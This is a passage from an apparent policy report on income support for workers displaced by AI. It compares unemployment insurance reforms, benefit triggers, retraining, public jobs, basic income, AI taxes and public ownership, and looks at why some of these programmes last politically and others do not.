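Two 52-year-olds might each lose a job that paid $1,000 a week and end up in one that pays $700. One worked for a shop that closed because a new road took away its customers, and the other for an insurer that used AI to automate its claims. If extra help were only for people who lost their jobs to AI, only the former insurance clerk would get it. One could argue that the government owes the clerk something because it encourages AI for the benefit of the whole country, but it builds roads for the same reason, so the argument applies equally to the shop worker.

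Tying aid to the cause of a job loss can be hard even when the cause is obvious, as it was in the pandemic. In 2020 Congress set up Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for people who were out of work because of COVID-19 and not covered by regular unemployment insurance. Several states asked for the reason only on the first claim. That autumn, the Department of Labor told those states that they needed a reason for every week. The states had to go back to everyone they had paid that year and treat people who didn't reply as overpaid, including some who had never received the notice. Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, written for the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, uses this history to argue against adding new programmes to a weak system.

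Ordinary unemployment insurance was slow in 2020 too. Weekly claims jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million, nearly every state's computer system crashed, and criminals flooded the new programmes with false claims. The programmes eventually paid $850 billion to 53 million people. Evermore concludes that states should repair their systems before the next crisis. An agency struggling to pay claims would struggle even more if it had to investigate why each layoff happened.

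*A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October 2026 by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to trade unions, also warns that Congress would have to keep renewing a separate AI programme. Trade Adjustment Assistance ended because Congress did not renew it.

### Tests that do not ask about AI

A government could target help without asking what caused the layoff, for example by giving more to people who lose their jobs in a mass layoff. Officials can count jobs more easily than they can judge motives. New York's definition covers the loss of at least 25 full-time jobs within 30 days if they make up at least a third of the staff at the site, or of 250 jobs at a site of any size (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). A layoff of 25 people would count at an office of 60 but not at an office of 200, even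 though the workers at the larger office would be no better off. A firm could also avoid the threshold by spreading its cuts over a longer period.

Alternatively, a government could list the occupations in which employment had fallen by, say, 10 percent in two years, and offer longer benefits to anyone laid off from them. This would reach the people most likely to need a new line of work, whatever caused the decline. It would do little yet for workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, because employment in that group has grown since 2022, although some individual occupations may have shrunk. Agencies would also need to know claimants' occupations, which were missing from most of the federal training records that Hyman and colleagues studied.

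A list based on predictions would be riskier than one based on measured losses. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them, but radiology has since become more popular than ever. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab uses this case in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* to warn against subsidies for particular jobs. Waiting for measured losses avoids that mistake, but help then arrives after many people have lost their jobs.

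Time out of work may be a better test than either, since Fallick and colleagues found the lasting losses mainly among people who had been jobless for a long time. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards has proposed a short, generous benefit, followed by a longer one with counselling, and then long-term support and training. People would get the most expensive help only if they still needed it, and agencies already know how many weeks each person has claimed. This test would miss the 52-year-old who quickly takes a job at $700 a week, so it would work best alongside wage insurance.

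### What unemployment insurance already covers

Unemployment insurance is the closest thing the United States has to universal help for displaced workers. It is for workers who lost their jobs through no fault of their own, whether the cause was automation, foreign competition or a recession. Claimants must have earned enough over a set period, usually about 12 months, and must be looking for work. These rules exclude many new graduates and part-time workers. Gig workers and the self-employed usually don't qualify either, because no employer pays unemployment tax for them.

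Only 27.3 percent of unemployed people received unemployment benefits in 2016–2019, according to an Economic Policy Institute table. Some of the others had resigned or used up their benefits. But almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified did not apply, partly because the rules and the application were confusing, according to a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics report cited by Equitable Growth. Equitable Growth also reports that the share receiving benefits rose to as much as 88 percent when Congress temporarily opened the system to gig workers and the self-employed during the pandemic.

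States set benefit amounts and time limits. Florida pays for at most 12 weeks and caps the weekly benefit at $275. Massachusetts pays for up to 30 weeks and replaces about half the pay of someone who earned $1,000 a week. The table shows what the 52-year-old would receive during a 26-week job search and the national minimum that Wyden has proposed.

| | Weekly benefit | Longest normal period | Total over a 26-week search | Share of lost pay |
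|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $275 | 12 weeks | $3,300 | 13% |
| Massachusetts | $500 | 30 weeks | $13,000 | 50% |
| Wyden's draft bill | $750 | 26 weeks | $19,500 | 75% |

The same layoff costs this worker almost $10,000 more in Florida than in Massachusetts, which is a bigger difference than many AI proposals would make.

Opponents of higher benefits argue that they keep people out of work, but even the study that Gramm and Solon cite implies at most 13 extra days of searching for 13 more weeks of benefits. Equitable Growth cites newer research on California from 2000 to 2020, which found that benefits did little to discourage work. Even 13 more days of searching might be worthwhile for the 52-year-old. At $700 a week, they would cost $1,300 in wages, which a job paying $25 a week more would make up in a year.

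Whether benefits lead to better jobs is less certain. Equitable Growth cites studies in which benefits helped low-income workers find steadier and better-paid work, and in which longer benefits improved the match between workers and jobs, especially for women, non-white workers and people with less education. When North Carolina made its benefits smaller and shorter in 2013, workers' wages and job matches got worse. The state made both changes at once, so it's unclear which caused the decline. Fallick and colleagues' results also suggest that a better match can't make up for a year-long search.

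In the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, many people used up their unemployment benefits before they found work, even though Congress had extended the benefits. Their household income and spending then fell sharply unless they could get other public assistance.

### Repairing it or adding to it

The Economic Policy Institute's 2026 plan would raise unemployment benefits and pay them for longer, set national eligibility rules, give employers less reason to block claims, design the service around workers, and collect better data to help them find jobs. Its 2021 reform plan gives an idea of the cost. The institute estimated that doubling the share of unemployed people who receive benefits, to 54.5 percent, and raising the average replacement rate from 39 to 69 percent would increase annual spending from $29.6 billion to $65.9 billion. That estimate assumed 4.2 percent unemployment, close to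 the October 2026 rate, and would be higher at today's wages.

Equitable Growth also wants benefits to be higher, last longer and be easier to qualify for. It would reconnect unemployment insurance with the Employment Service, the public agency that matches jobseekers with vacancies. Evermore calls the agency underfunded and largely forgotten, and thinks most displaced workers need a long course less than they need someone to help them see where else their skills could be useful. Mathematica's trial supports this, since staff help did better than access to funded training.

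Wyden's bill combines a universal base with extra help for some workers. Under the draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly amount would be

benefit = the smaller of (0.75 × H / 13) and M, with M ≥ 2/3 × A

H is the worker's earnings in the best quarter of the base period (the year of work that the state examines), M is the state's maximum benefit, and A is the state's average weekly wage. The 52-year-old earned $13,000 a quarter, so the first figure is $750. The worker would get the full $750 in any state where the average weekly wage was at least $1,125. The draft would also create an allowance for jobseekers the ordinary system leaves out, such as gig workers.

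On top of this base, a programme called Transition Wages would support some displaced workers while they retrained. The Senate Finance Committee describes it as help for people displaced by "AI disruption", while *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes it as help for people displaced by technological change, for up to 26 more weeks. Even if the rule covered all technological change, officials would still have to decide whether the clerks lost their jobs because of the insurer's software or because it had lost customers. But a clerk who failed the test would keep the improved basic benefit, so a wrong decision would do less harm than under Trade Adjustment Assistance.

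Under the bill, benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. An AI shock could be severe for some groups without pushing unemployment near that level. The American labour force is about 170 million, so if all 6.1 million exposed workers whom Manning and colleagues thought least able to adapt lost their jobs at once, national unemployment would rise from 4.1 percent to about 7.7 percent. Only some states would reach 8.5 percent.

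In October, Blake thought the bill had little chance of getting through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. Many of the other AI bills in Congress focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

Gimbel argues for simple repairs to unemployment insurance over any new AI scheme, because it already exists in every state and nobody can tell in advance whether AI will hurt young programmers, middle-aged clerks or hardly anyone. "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders," Gimbel writes. Gimbel also argues that the economy found other work for most people displaced by earlier technologies, such as industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. Dynan and colleagues likewise favour policies that would work under several possible futures. Equitable Growth agrees that unemployment insurance needs repair but thinks it would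 still fall short if AI permanently eliminated a large share of jobs, because it was designed to support people through temporary downturns.

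## What still works if displacement is fast or permanent?

Most help for displaced workers is designed for people who will find another job, even if it takes months and pays less. That is reasonable if AI removes jobs slowly while employers create others. If many people lose their jobs at once, claims can overwhelm the offices that pay benefits, as they did in 2020. If the jobs never come back, support that depends on finding new work reaches fewer and fewer people.

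### Why pace matters

Suppose 120,000 clerks are spread evenly over a 40-year career, so that about 3,000 retire each year, and AI removes a third of their jobs. If the 40,000 jobs disappear over a little more than 13 years, employers can cut them all by not replacing people who retire. If they disappear over three years, retirement accounts for only 9,000 of them and employers lay off 31,000 people. Resignations would reduce the layoffs, but few people resign when other offices are cutting jobs too.

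The slow decline also forces about 3,000 young people a year who would have become clerks to find another occupation. That is easier at 22 than at 52, provided that other occupations are hiring.

Dynan and colleagues modelled two futures in which AI eliminates jobs over 30 years. In the milder one, new jobs emerge but displaced workers have trouble getting them. Unemployment ends up 1 percentage point higher than it would otherwise be, and labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is 1 point lower. In the more severe one, many jobs disappear for good. Unemployment rises by 2 points and participation falls by 4. The economy is 35 percent larger than it would be without AI, but all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households.

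The share of adults who have a job combines the two measures:

employment rate = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

If 62 percent of adults participate and unemployment starts at October's 4.1 percent, the two futures look like this.

| | Start | New jobs emerge | Permanent job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 62% | 61% | 58% |
| Unemployment | 4.1% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Adults with a job | 59.5% | 57.9% | 54.5% |
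| Fewer people in work, at today's population | – | about 4 million | about 14 million |

Spread over 30 years, even the loss of 14 million jobs comes to about 460,000 a year, less than a fifth of the 2.5 million Americans displaced in an average year. More people than that would be laid off, since some would lose a job and find another, but the yearly numbers would not look like a crisis. If the same loss happened in three years, 4.6 million jobs would disappear each year. Dynan and colleagues assumed a moderate pace in both futures, so neither covers a sudden wave of layoffs, which they expect would be more disruptive. Existing programmes therefore have to cope with three cases: a gradual decline, a fast shock followed by recovery, and a permanent shortage of jobs.

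### Where existing help runs out

Over the two years after a layoff, the 52-year-old's income depends mostly on how long it takes to find a new job. The figures below assume unemployment benefits of $500 a week for 26 weeks and wage insurance on the terms of the former US program.

| | New job at $700 after 26 weeks | New job at $700 after 52 weeks | No new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $54,600 | $36,400 | $0 |
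| Unemployment insurance | $13,000 | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Wage insurance | $10,000 | $7,800 | $0 |
| Total | $77,600 | $57,200 | $13,000 |
| Share of what the old job would have paid | 75% | 55% | 13% |

Unemployment insurance is the best suited of these programmes to a fast shock followed by recovery. Spending on it rises automatically as more people claim. Its weak point is the 26-week limit, because most people take longer to find work in a slump. Longer benefits also do less harm in a slump. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, who found that the best replacement rate is higher when jobs are scarce. If ten people compete for one vacancy, nine will miss out however hard they all search, so the country loses little when a benefit makes someone search less.

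If the shortage of work is permanent, repeated extensions turn the benefit into a pension based on a job that no longer exists. A two-year limit like Denmark's would give a worker who finds no work $52,000 instead of $13,000, but then the payments would stop as well. Anthropic suggests that benefits should move towards a common floor as extensions lengthen, because it is hard to justify paying people for years in proportion to their old earnings.

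Wage insurance suits a gradual decline, in which most people find work at lower pay. In a slump, the payments come late, and in a permanent shortage of jobs, they would mainly help some applicants take the remaining jobs ahead of others.

Danish-style programmes have a similar limit, because the duty to search and the threat of a compulsory programme work only if firms are hiring, as Danish firms still were after the 2008 crisis. Without vacancies, the duty would mostly punish people for failing to find work.

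### Training more people for the same vacancies

If a town has 100 unemployed people and 60 vacancies, and everyone has the same chance of finding work, that chance is 60 percent. If the government trains 20 of them and employers hire 16 of the trainees, the other 80 people compete for the remaining 44 jobs, so their chance falls to 55 percent. An evaluation comparing the two groups would find that training raised the chance of a job by 25 percentage points, but the number of people in work would still be 60. Economists call this a displacement effect or crowding-out.

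Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested whether helping some jobseekers hurts others' chances of finding work. They studied a programme in France between 2007 and 2010, in which the government paid private agencies up to €2,100 per person to help young graduates find and keep jobs. The researchers randomly chose what share of eligible jobseekers in each of 235 areas would be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly chose who in each area would get the offer. This let them compare jobseekers who were not offered help in areas where others were with jobseekers in areas where nobody was.

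According to J-PAL's *Job Placement and Displacement*, a summary of the trial, jobseekers offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than others in the same areas. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have one than jobseekers in areas without the programme. The offer therefore made people only about 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job than if the programme had not existed, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. After a year, those offered counselling no longer had an advantage over others in their areas. In the most competitive job markets, people who missed out on counselling offered in their area were 7.7 points less likely to have a long-term job than similar people in areas without the programme.

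The trial involved nearly 30,000 people, mostly in their mid-twenties, and only 35 percent of those offered counselling enrolled. Counselling helps people apply for jobs, whereas training, such as a nursing course, can fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. Training can therefore raise total employment where employers lack qualified applicants, and sector programmes target those places. But if AI displaced several million office workers at once, programmes would send many of them towards the same few occupations with shortages, and the shortages would soon end.

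Denmark's early meetings and compulsory programmes may have had the same problem. In *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, Gautier, Muller and colleagues modelled a national programme using the slower job-finding among people outside the Danish trial. They found that it would leave the country worse off, although an ordinary cost-benefit comparison implied the opposite, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Paper by fellows Pieter Gautier and Bas van der Klaauw*. Michael Svarer, who with Kreiner credits the programmes with Denmark's low unemployment, was one of the researchers. The result weakens the case for copying the Danish meetings nationally, but it comes from a model, and the trial covered two counties.

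Even when jobs return, displaced workers may not get them. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by David Autor and others, which looked at American areas that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports. Employment in those areas generally recovered in full, but almost entirely because new people entered the local workforce rather than because displaced workers went back to work.

### Keeping people in the jobs they have

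Governments can also respond to a fast shock by preventing layoffs. Under short-time work, a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of its staff, and the government makes up part of the lost pay. The insurer that employed 120 clerks at $1,000 a week and now needs only 80 could lay off 40 people, who would each draw $500 a week in benefits. Or it could cut all 120 to two-thirds of their hours, and the government could pay half of the $333 a week that each loses. Either way, the public pays $20,000 a week. Layoffs would leave 40 clerks with half their income, while short-time work would reduce the income of all 120 by a sixth, and nobody would lose a job that suits them.

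If business picks up after a year, the insurer still has its trained staff and the subsidy ends. If it doesn't, short-time work becomes expensive. At the retirement rate assumed earlier, the insurer would lose three clerks a year and take about 13 years to shrink to 80. Meanwhile, the subsidy would pay people to stay at a firm that doesn't need them, whereas unemployment benefits end when someone finds another job.

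Anthropic proposes a related measure, a multi-year tax credit for companies that adopt AI and move staff into substantially different roles. It cites research showing that short-time work preserved jobs in recessions but could also prop up unproductive firms, and it warns of fraud. Some firms would also collect the credit for workers they would have kept anyway.

The government could also slow the adoption of AI. In the clerks example, stretching the decline from three years to ten would cut layoffs from 31,000 to 10,000. Anthropic says it would support rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10 percent. It wants them to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals. Countries face the same problem.

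If jobs were permanently scarce, some people could stop work earlier to make room for others. Dynan and colleagues suggest lowering the age for a full Social Security pension, now 67, and encouraging shorter weeks. They cite a German study in which long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while employed people's satisfaction hardly changed. Earlier retirement would help only if the retirees' jobs suited the people who needed work. It would not help the 52-year-old unless the pension age fell by a decade or more.

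### Public jobs or cash

If private employers permanently need fewer people, the government can employ people who can't find work or give everyone an income. The United States has tried large-scale public employment before. Unemployment was above 14 percent every year from 1931 to 1940, and the two main federal job programmes each employed about 3 million people when the labour force was about 50 million.

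Dynan and colleagues think such jobs would have to require little training or equipment, give people a sense of purpose, and not replace private work. They doubt that construction still qualifies, since it now depends on skilled workers and machinery. They favour care for children and older people, which many families will want but be unable to afford. AI-controlled machines will do some of this care, but Dynan and colleagues expect demand for human carers to stay high.

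A $700-a-week job costs $36,400 a year in wages. Employing the 14 million people missing from work in the permanent-loss scenario would cost about $510 billion a year, before health insurance, supervisors or materials. The total could be much higher, because people already unemployed or in worse-paid jobs might apply too.

A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for each person would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. It would cost about ten times as much as the public jobs because it would also go to people who have not lost work. If it replaced existing benefits, money would move from poor households to middle-income ones, and from disabled people and families with children to people with neither disabilities nor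 children.

For the 52-year-old who took the $700-a-week job, $15,000 a year would replace almost all of the $15,600 wage gap, ignoring any extra tax. If the same worker had no job, it would come to $288 a week. That is much less than unemployment benefits or a public job would pay, but the payments would not run out.

Work gives people more than money, which is a better objection to basic income than the common one that people would stop working. Studies of smaller unconditional payments found modest to moderate effects on how much people work, and in a permanent shortage of jobs it would hardly matter if some people worked less. In an experiment in a refugee camp, cited by Dynan and colleagues, paid work improved wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those employed would have kept working without pay for a time. A refugee camp offers little else to do, so the result may not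 carry over to a rich country.

### Plans that grow with the damage

Nobody knows which of the three cases will occur, so several recent plans would start small and expand if losses mounted. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) combines temporary insurance, called AI Adjustment Insurance, with a small cash payment to everyone, called the Digital Dividend. In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which it calls exploratory and summarizes in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. Anthropic published its framework two months later.

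Politicians have made more specific proposals. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, announced an "AI Dividend" in April and described it in *AI Is Moving Fast*. In August three House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which is the closest of these plans to a job guarantee. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, gives the sponsors' account. Senator Brian Schatz was planning two bills, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), and its *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes a proposal for public ownership.

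| Plan | What starts or enlarges it | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marinescu | Insurance when AI displaces a worker; larger dividend if jobs become scarce across the economy | A tax on the digital sector, for the dividend | Displaced workers, then everyone |
| Anthropic | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks | Mostly the federal budget; possibly taxes on capital, consumption or AI use at the highest level | Workers changing jobs, then the unemployed, then a large share of the population |
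| OpenAI | AI disruption beyond "defined thresholds" | Taxes on capital and AI-driven gains | Displaced workers; all citizens through a public fund |
| Bores | Sustained falls in participation, squeezed wages in affected sectors, or fast AI productivity growth without new jobs | AI users, AI companies' shareholders, and firms that replace workers | Americans through direct payments; training and public oversight of AI |
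| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Tax rate rises with unemployment | Large AI companies | People hired into publicly funded jobs |
| Schatz's planned bills | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters; the tax needs no trigger | AI companies, through a tax on revenue | Displaced workers, through retraining with a living stipend and jobs in government |
| Sanders's plan | None; an immediate transfer of shares | Shareholders of companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue | All Americans, through a 5% annual dividend |

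Marinescu's plan includes insurance for people between jobs and a dividend for a future in which many will not find another job. But the insurance covers only workers displaced by AI, and it would be hard to prove why someone lost a job.

Anthropic's first level includes wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for all Americans. At 10 percent unemployment, it would add longer benefits and payments to people whose benefits had run out. For the highest level, it lists basic income, public investment funds and new taxes as possibilities, but says it is not ready to recommend specific policies. It also warns that measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if the shock is permanent, because they tie income more closely to having a job.

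The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would pay for jobs in child care, elder care, housing and infrastructure. Dynan and colleagues' doubts about construction apply to the housing and infrastructure jobs. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours a week, health insurance, paid leave and at least the applicable minimum wage. At the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, 30 hours would pay $218 a week, less than half of the 52-year-old's unemployment benefit, so a lot would depend on what local employers chose to pay.

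AI companies gain if governments compensate workers for job losses instead of preventing them. Anthropic lists levies on AI use only at its highest level, after unemployment has passed historical peaks. It also wants the investment accounts to hold shares in AI companies, which they cannot do now, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Millions of account holders would then benefit when those shares rose. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* objected that OpenAI's paper also asks for energy subsidies and that the public fund it proposes would work through "vague mechanisms".

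Some of what the companies propose would cost them money, though. Rules to slow displacement would reduce Anthropic's sales. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a 3 percent tax on revenue from AI models a reasonable solution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Sanders that the public should own a stake in AI companies. Neither company answered when Osmonbekov asked whether it supported the proposals in Congress.

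### How a trigger can fail

A trigger should bring help before people need it, but official figures only show what has already happened. Schatz's rule requires two quarters of unemployment above 5.5 percent. If the 52-year-old lost their job on the first day of those two quarters, the 26 weeks of benefits would run out just as the government confirmed that the threshold had been met. Training places and public jobs would take longer still. Since 1970, a US programme has lengthened benefits in states with high unemployment. Anthropic says the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass additional emergency extensions.

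The unemployment rate can also miss most of the damage, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the milder of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, unemployment reaches 5.1 percent. That would slightly raise the tax in the House bill, whose rates start to rise when unemployment passes 5 percent, but would not meet Schatz's threshold. In the permanent-loss scenario, unemployment reaches only 6.1 percent, even though 14 million fewer people are working. That would trigger Schatz's rule, but not Wyden's longest benefits, which require 8.5 percent, or Anthropic's 10 percent level. Anthropic also tells governments to watch labor force participation, wages and underemployment, but sets no levels for them.

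The employment rate would capture the whole loss, but it also falls when the population ages or more people go to college. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 avoids most of that, though it leaves out older workers, who struggle most to find new jobs, and the youngest, whose hiring has already weakened. Layoff counts would do worse because they miss slower hiring. A Senate witness quoted in PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI's Impact on US Workforce* called the evidence "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs". A rule that used several indicators would miss less of the loss but raise more false alarms.

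If unemployment rises because of a banking crisis rather than AI, automatically extending benefits does little harm, because people still need longer payments. An automatic tax increase on AI companies is harder to defend in that case, since their rate would go up because banks had failed.

Bores says triggers would keep the dividend free of "political discretion". Participation is a published number, but somebody would have to decide which sectors count as affected and how much productivity growth AI had caused. Those decisions would resemble the ones investigators made for Trade Adjustment Assistance, where approvals collapsed after a new administration took over. Congress could also repeal even a purely numerical rule, or refuse to fund the agency that carries it out.

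Data errors would do less harm under a sliding scale than under a single threshold. If benefits lasted four weeks longer for each half-point rise in unemployment, a worker would lose a few weeks of payments to a small error instead of a whole programme. The House bill's tax is somewhat similar, since its rate rises with unemployment.

### Taxing capital, taxing AI or owning a share

If AI reduces what people earn, it also reduces the payroll and income taxes that pay for much of their support. In their permanent-loss scenario, Dynan and colleagues assume that the federal government would collect about 15 percent of the extra capital income, compared with an average tax rate of 25.9 percent on the richest fifth's income. Federal debt after 30 years would still be lower than now projected, by an amount equal to 49 percent of GDP. If the richest fifth received part of the gains as wages, the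 reduction would equal 94 percent of GDP. Some of the improvement is illusory because it depends on Congress letting spending shrink as a share of the economy.

The most direct response would be to raise taxes on profits, capital gains or wealth. These taxes reach the gains from AI whichever industry they end up in, but they discourage investment, and owners can move capital abroad. An alternative is to tax spending above a moderate amount, so that the burden falls mainly on the wealthy. This tax would also apply to unspent fortunes made before it began, once people spent them.

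Several plans would tax AI, usually by the token, the small unit of text companies use to measure and sell AI services. The House bill would charge 2 percent of the value of tokens or 3 percent of revenue from AI services, whichever was higher. Its lead sponsor, Greg Casar, argued in an op-ed for The American Prospect that such a tax would slow job losses and pay for new jobs. At the starting rate of 3 percent of revenue, every $100 billion of AI revenue would yield $3 billion, enough for about 82,000 jobs at $36,400 each. Paying for 14 million jobs would require $17 trillion of AI revenue or a far higher tax rate.

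The tax also depends on AI companies collecting much of the gain. If competition keeps AI cheap, the gain will go to the firms that use it and to their customers, and a tax on AI revenue will raise little however many jobs disappear. Firms can also run openly available models on their own computers without buying tokens. The bill would then tax the firm, but only if it used the model to cut workforce costs, so officials would again have to establish why the firm had fewer staff.

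Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings think an AI tax would slow adoption and do far less than its supporters hope. They would prefer to change how the government taxes capital in general. If work is permanently scarce, that looks like the sounder source of money. A small AI tax could still be useful for a programme that starts small, because companies already count tokens for billing.

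Public ownership would give the government a direct share of profits. Bores proposes warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If a share costs $100 today and the warrant's price is $300, the warrant would pay nothing unless the share price more than tripled. At $500, the government would gain $200 a share. The public would collect most if AI companies became extraordinarily valuable, which Bores expects to happen if they replace human labour on a large scale. But the payouts would not track job losses exactly, because AI companies could grow rich without displacing many people, or cheap rivals could displace millions while the shares of the companies covered by the warrants stayed flat.

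Sanders's plan would transfer 50 percent of large AI companies to a public fund. For every $1 trillion of shares in the fund, a 5 percent dividend would pay each American about $150 a year. Dynan and colleagues think public ownership would be harder for companies to avoid than a tax, and harder for a later Congress to undo. But policymakers would have to define an AI company and decide whether the fund should influence the firms it partly owns. The shares could also fall in value, and if the fund had borrowed to buy them, taxpayers would bear the loss.

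Ownership also takes time to pay off. Money invested at a real return of 5 percent a year takes about 14 years to double, and Anthropic concedes that its accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting to buy modest amounts of shares now, or setting a rule to start when capital's share of national income passes a fixed level. Waiting for that level means buying after share prices have risen, when the owners would have more money to oppose the purchase.

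## What makes worker protection last politically?

Protection against job loss has to be in force when the losses come, which may be many years after a legislature votes for it. A durable programme survives changes of government, keeps its funding and keeps reaching the people who need it. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) survived eleven changes of president before it lapsed in 2022, but for long stretches officials approved almost nobody. American unemployment insurance has never lapsed, yet most unemployed people don't receive it.

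### Why Social Security lasted and TAA did not

| | How long the law runs | How people qualify | Who can claim | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security pensions | No end date | Years of payroll contributions | Almost all workers, once they retire | Retirees and everyone who expects to retire |
| US unemployment insurance | No end date | Recent earnings from an employer | Most employees, but few gig workers or new graduates | Mainly unions, which represent about a tenth of workers |
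| Danish and Swedish benefit funds | No end date | Fund membership and a work record | Most workers | The unions that run most of the funds |
| TAA | Until the next expiry date | A federal investigator's approval | Workers who lost jobs to imports or offshoring | Unions, as a second choice after tariffs |

An end date makes a program easier to stop, because opponents can let it expire without voting against anyone's benefit. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) stopped taking applications in 2022 because Congress did not renew it. Social Security pensions continue without such a renewal.

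A permanent programme can also lose value if legislators do nothing. The law raises Social Security pensions for each new group of retirees in line with wages, as Dynan and colleagues describe, but in many states the cap on unemployment benefits rises only if legislators vote to raise it. A cap of $500 a week replaces half of a $1,000 weekly wage today. If wages grew 3 percent a year and the cap did not change, it would replace 28 percent of the pay for the same job in twenty years.

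Workers pay into Social Security, so they tend to see the pension as something they have earned. TAA recipients got help because an official accepted that imports had contributed to their job loss. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, as political bargains that can outlast terms of office and party differences. Both programmes cover people in every state and both parties. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers blamed AI for about one job cut for every 1,200 people in the labour force. A programme for those workers alone would have few voters behind it. They might also lean towards one party, since Brookings reports that Democrats are somewhat more likely than Republicans to work in occupations exposed to AI.

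Unions supported TAA but cared more about keeping tariffs, and by the 1970s they were calling the programme "burial insurance", according to Leibenluft. In 1973 President Nixon proposed to shrink TAA and phase it out in favour of better unemployment benefits for everyone, and the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, also opposed TAA for a time. Businesses and conservatives thought it wasteful and feared it would lead to a larger welfare state. Workers who had lost their jobs were poorly placed to organise on their own behalf.

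Presidents and party leaders mostly took an interest in compensating people hurt by trade when they needed votes for a trade agreement. After 2015, Congress split over the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed Pacific trade agreement, and President Trump turned to tariffs. With no agreement to pass, leaders had less to gain from offering compensation. Similarly, if Congress created an AI fund to win support for light regulation of AI companies, the fund's sponsors would have less reason to protect it once the regulation was settled.

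TAA's reputation also mattered. Experts called it a failure in 1971 and again in 1987, partly because early evaluations found little benefit. Hyman's more favourable estimates came out in 2018, four years before the programme lapsed. Help for whole communities fared even worse politically. The Senate approved a version in 2002, but negotiators dropped it. Congress passed one in 2009 but had repealed it by 2012, on the argument that it duplicated another agency's work.

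### Does compensation reduce backlash?

Politicians who favour trade or new technology have a selfish reason to support compensation for workers if compensation makes voters less hostile to the change. Leibenluft summarises three studies that tested this with TAA records.

Yotam Margalit of Tel Aviv University studied the 2004 presidential election, using applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to estimate how many workers in each area had lost jobs to foreign competition. Voters punished the party in power, George W. Bush's Republicans, more for these job losses than for others. The punishment was larger where officials had turned down more TAA applicants. Margalit checked whether officials had refused more claims in places that already leaned Democratic, which could have produced the same pattern, and rejected that explanation.

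Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc used 25 years of data to test whether compensation reduces demands for trade protection. Counties with a stronger record of successful petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) produced fewer petitions for tariff relief. Rejected TAA petitions had no such effect, so the reduction seems to have come from the help itself rather than from applying for it.

Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Trump did worse in 2016 in counties where officials had approved a larger share of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) petitions, in both the Republican primary and the general election. The differences were statistically significant but modest.

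One would expect only a modest effect from so small a programme. In a county with 50,000 voters and 200 approved workers, Trump's vote share would fall by 0.4 percentage points even if the help turned all 200 workers away from him. Relatives and neighbours could add only a little to that.

All three studies compare places, so they can't show how the workers who received help voted. Approval also wasn't random, and counties where officials approved most petitions may have had better-organised employers, or a different mix of industries, than counties where they refused most. This selection made approved workers look worse off than rejected ones in Hyman's simplest comparison of earnings. All three studies found an effect in the same direction, which makes it more believable, but its size is uncertain.

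Margalit's finding on refusals is the most useful for AI policy. A government that promises help and then turns applicants down may anger the people it meant to win over, and a test of whether AI caused the layoff would lead to many refusals. The study doesn't show that refusing claims is worse than having no programme, because the programme existed everywhere in 2004. It also concerns foreign competition, which voters seem to resent more than other causes of job loss. Nobody yet knows whether they will see AI the same way.

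### What Americans want done about AI and jobs

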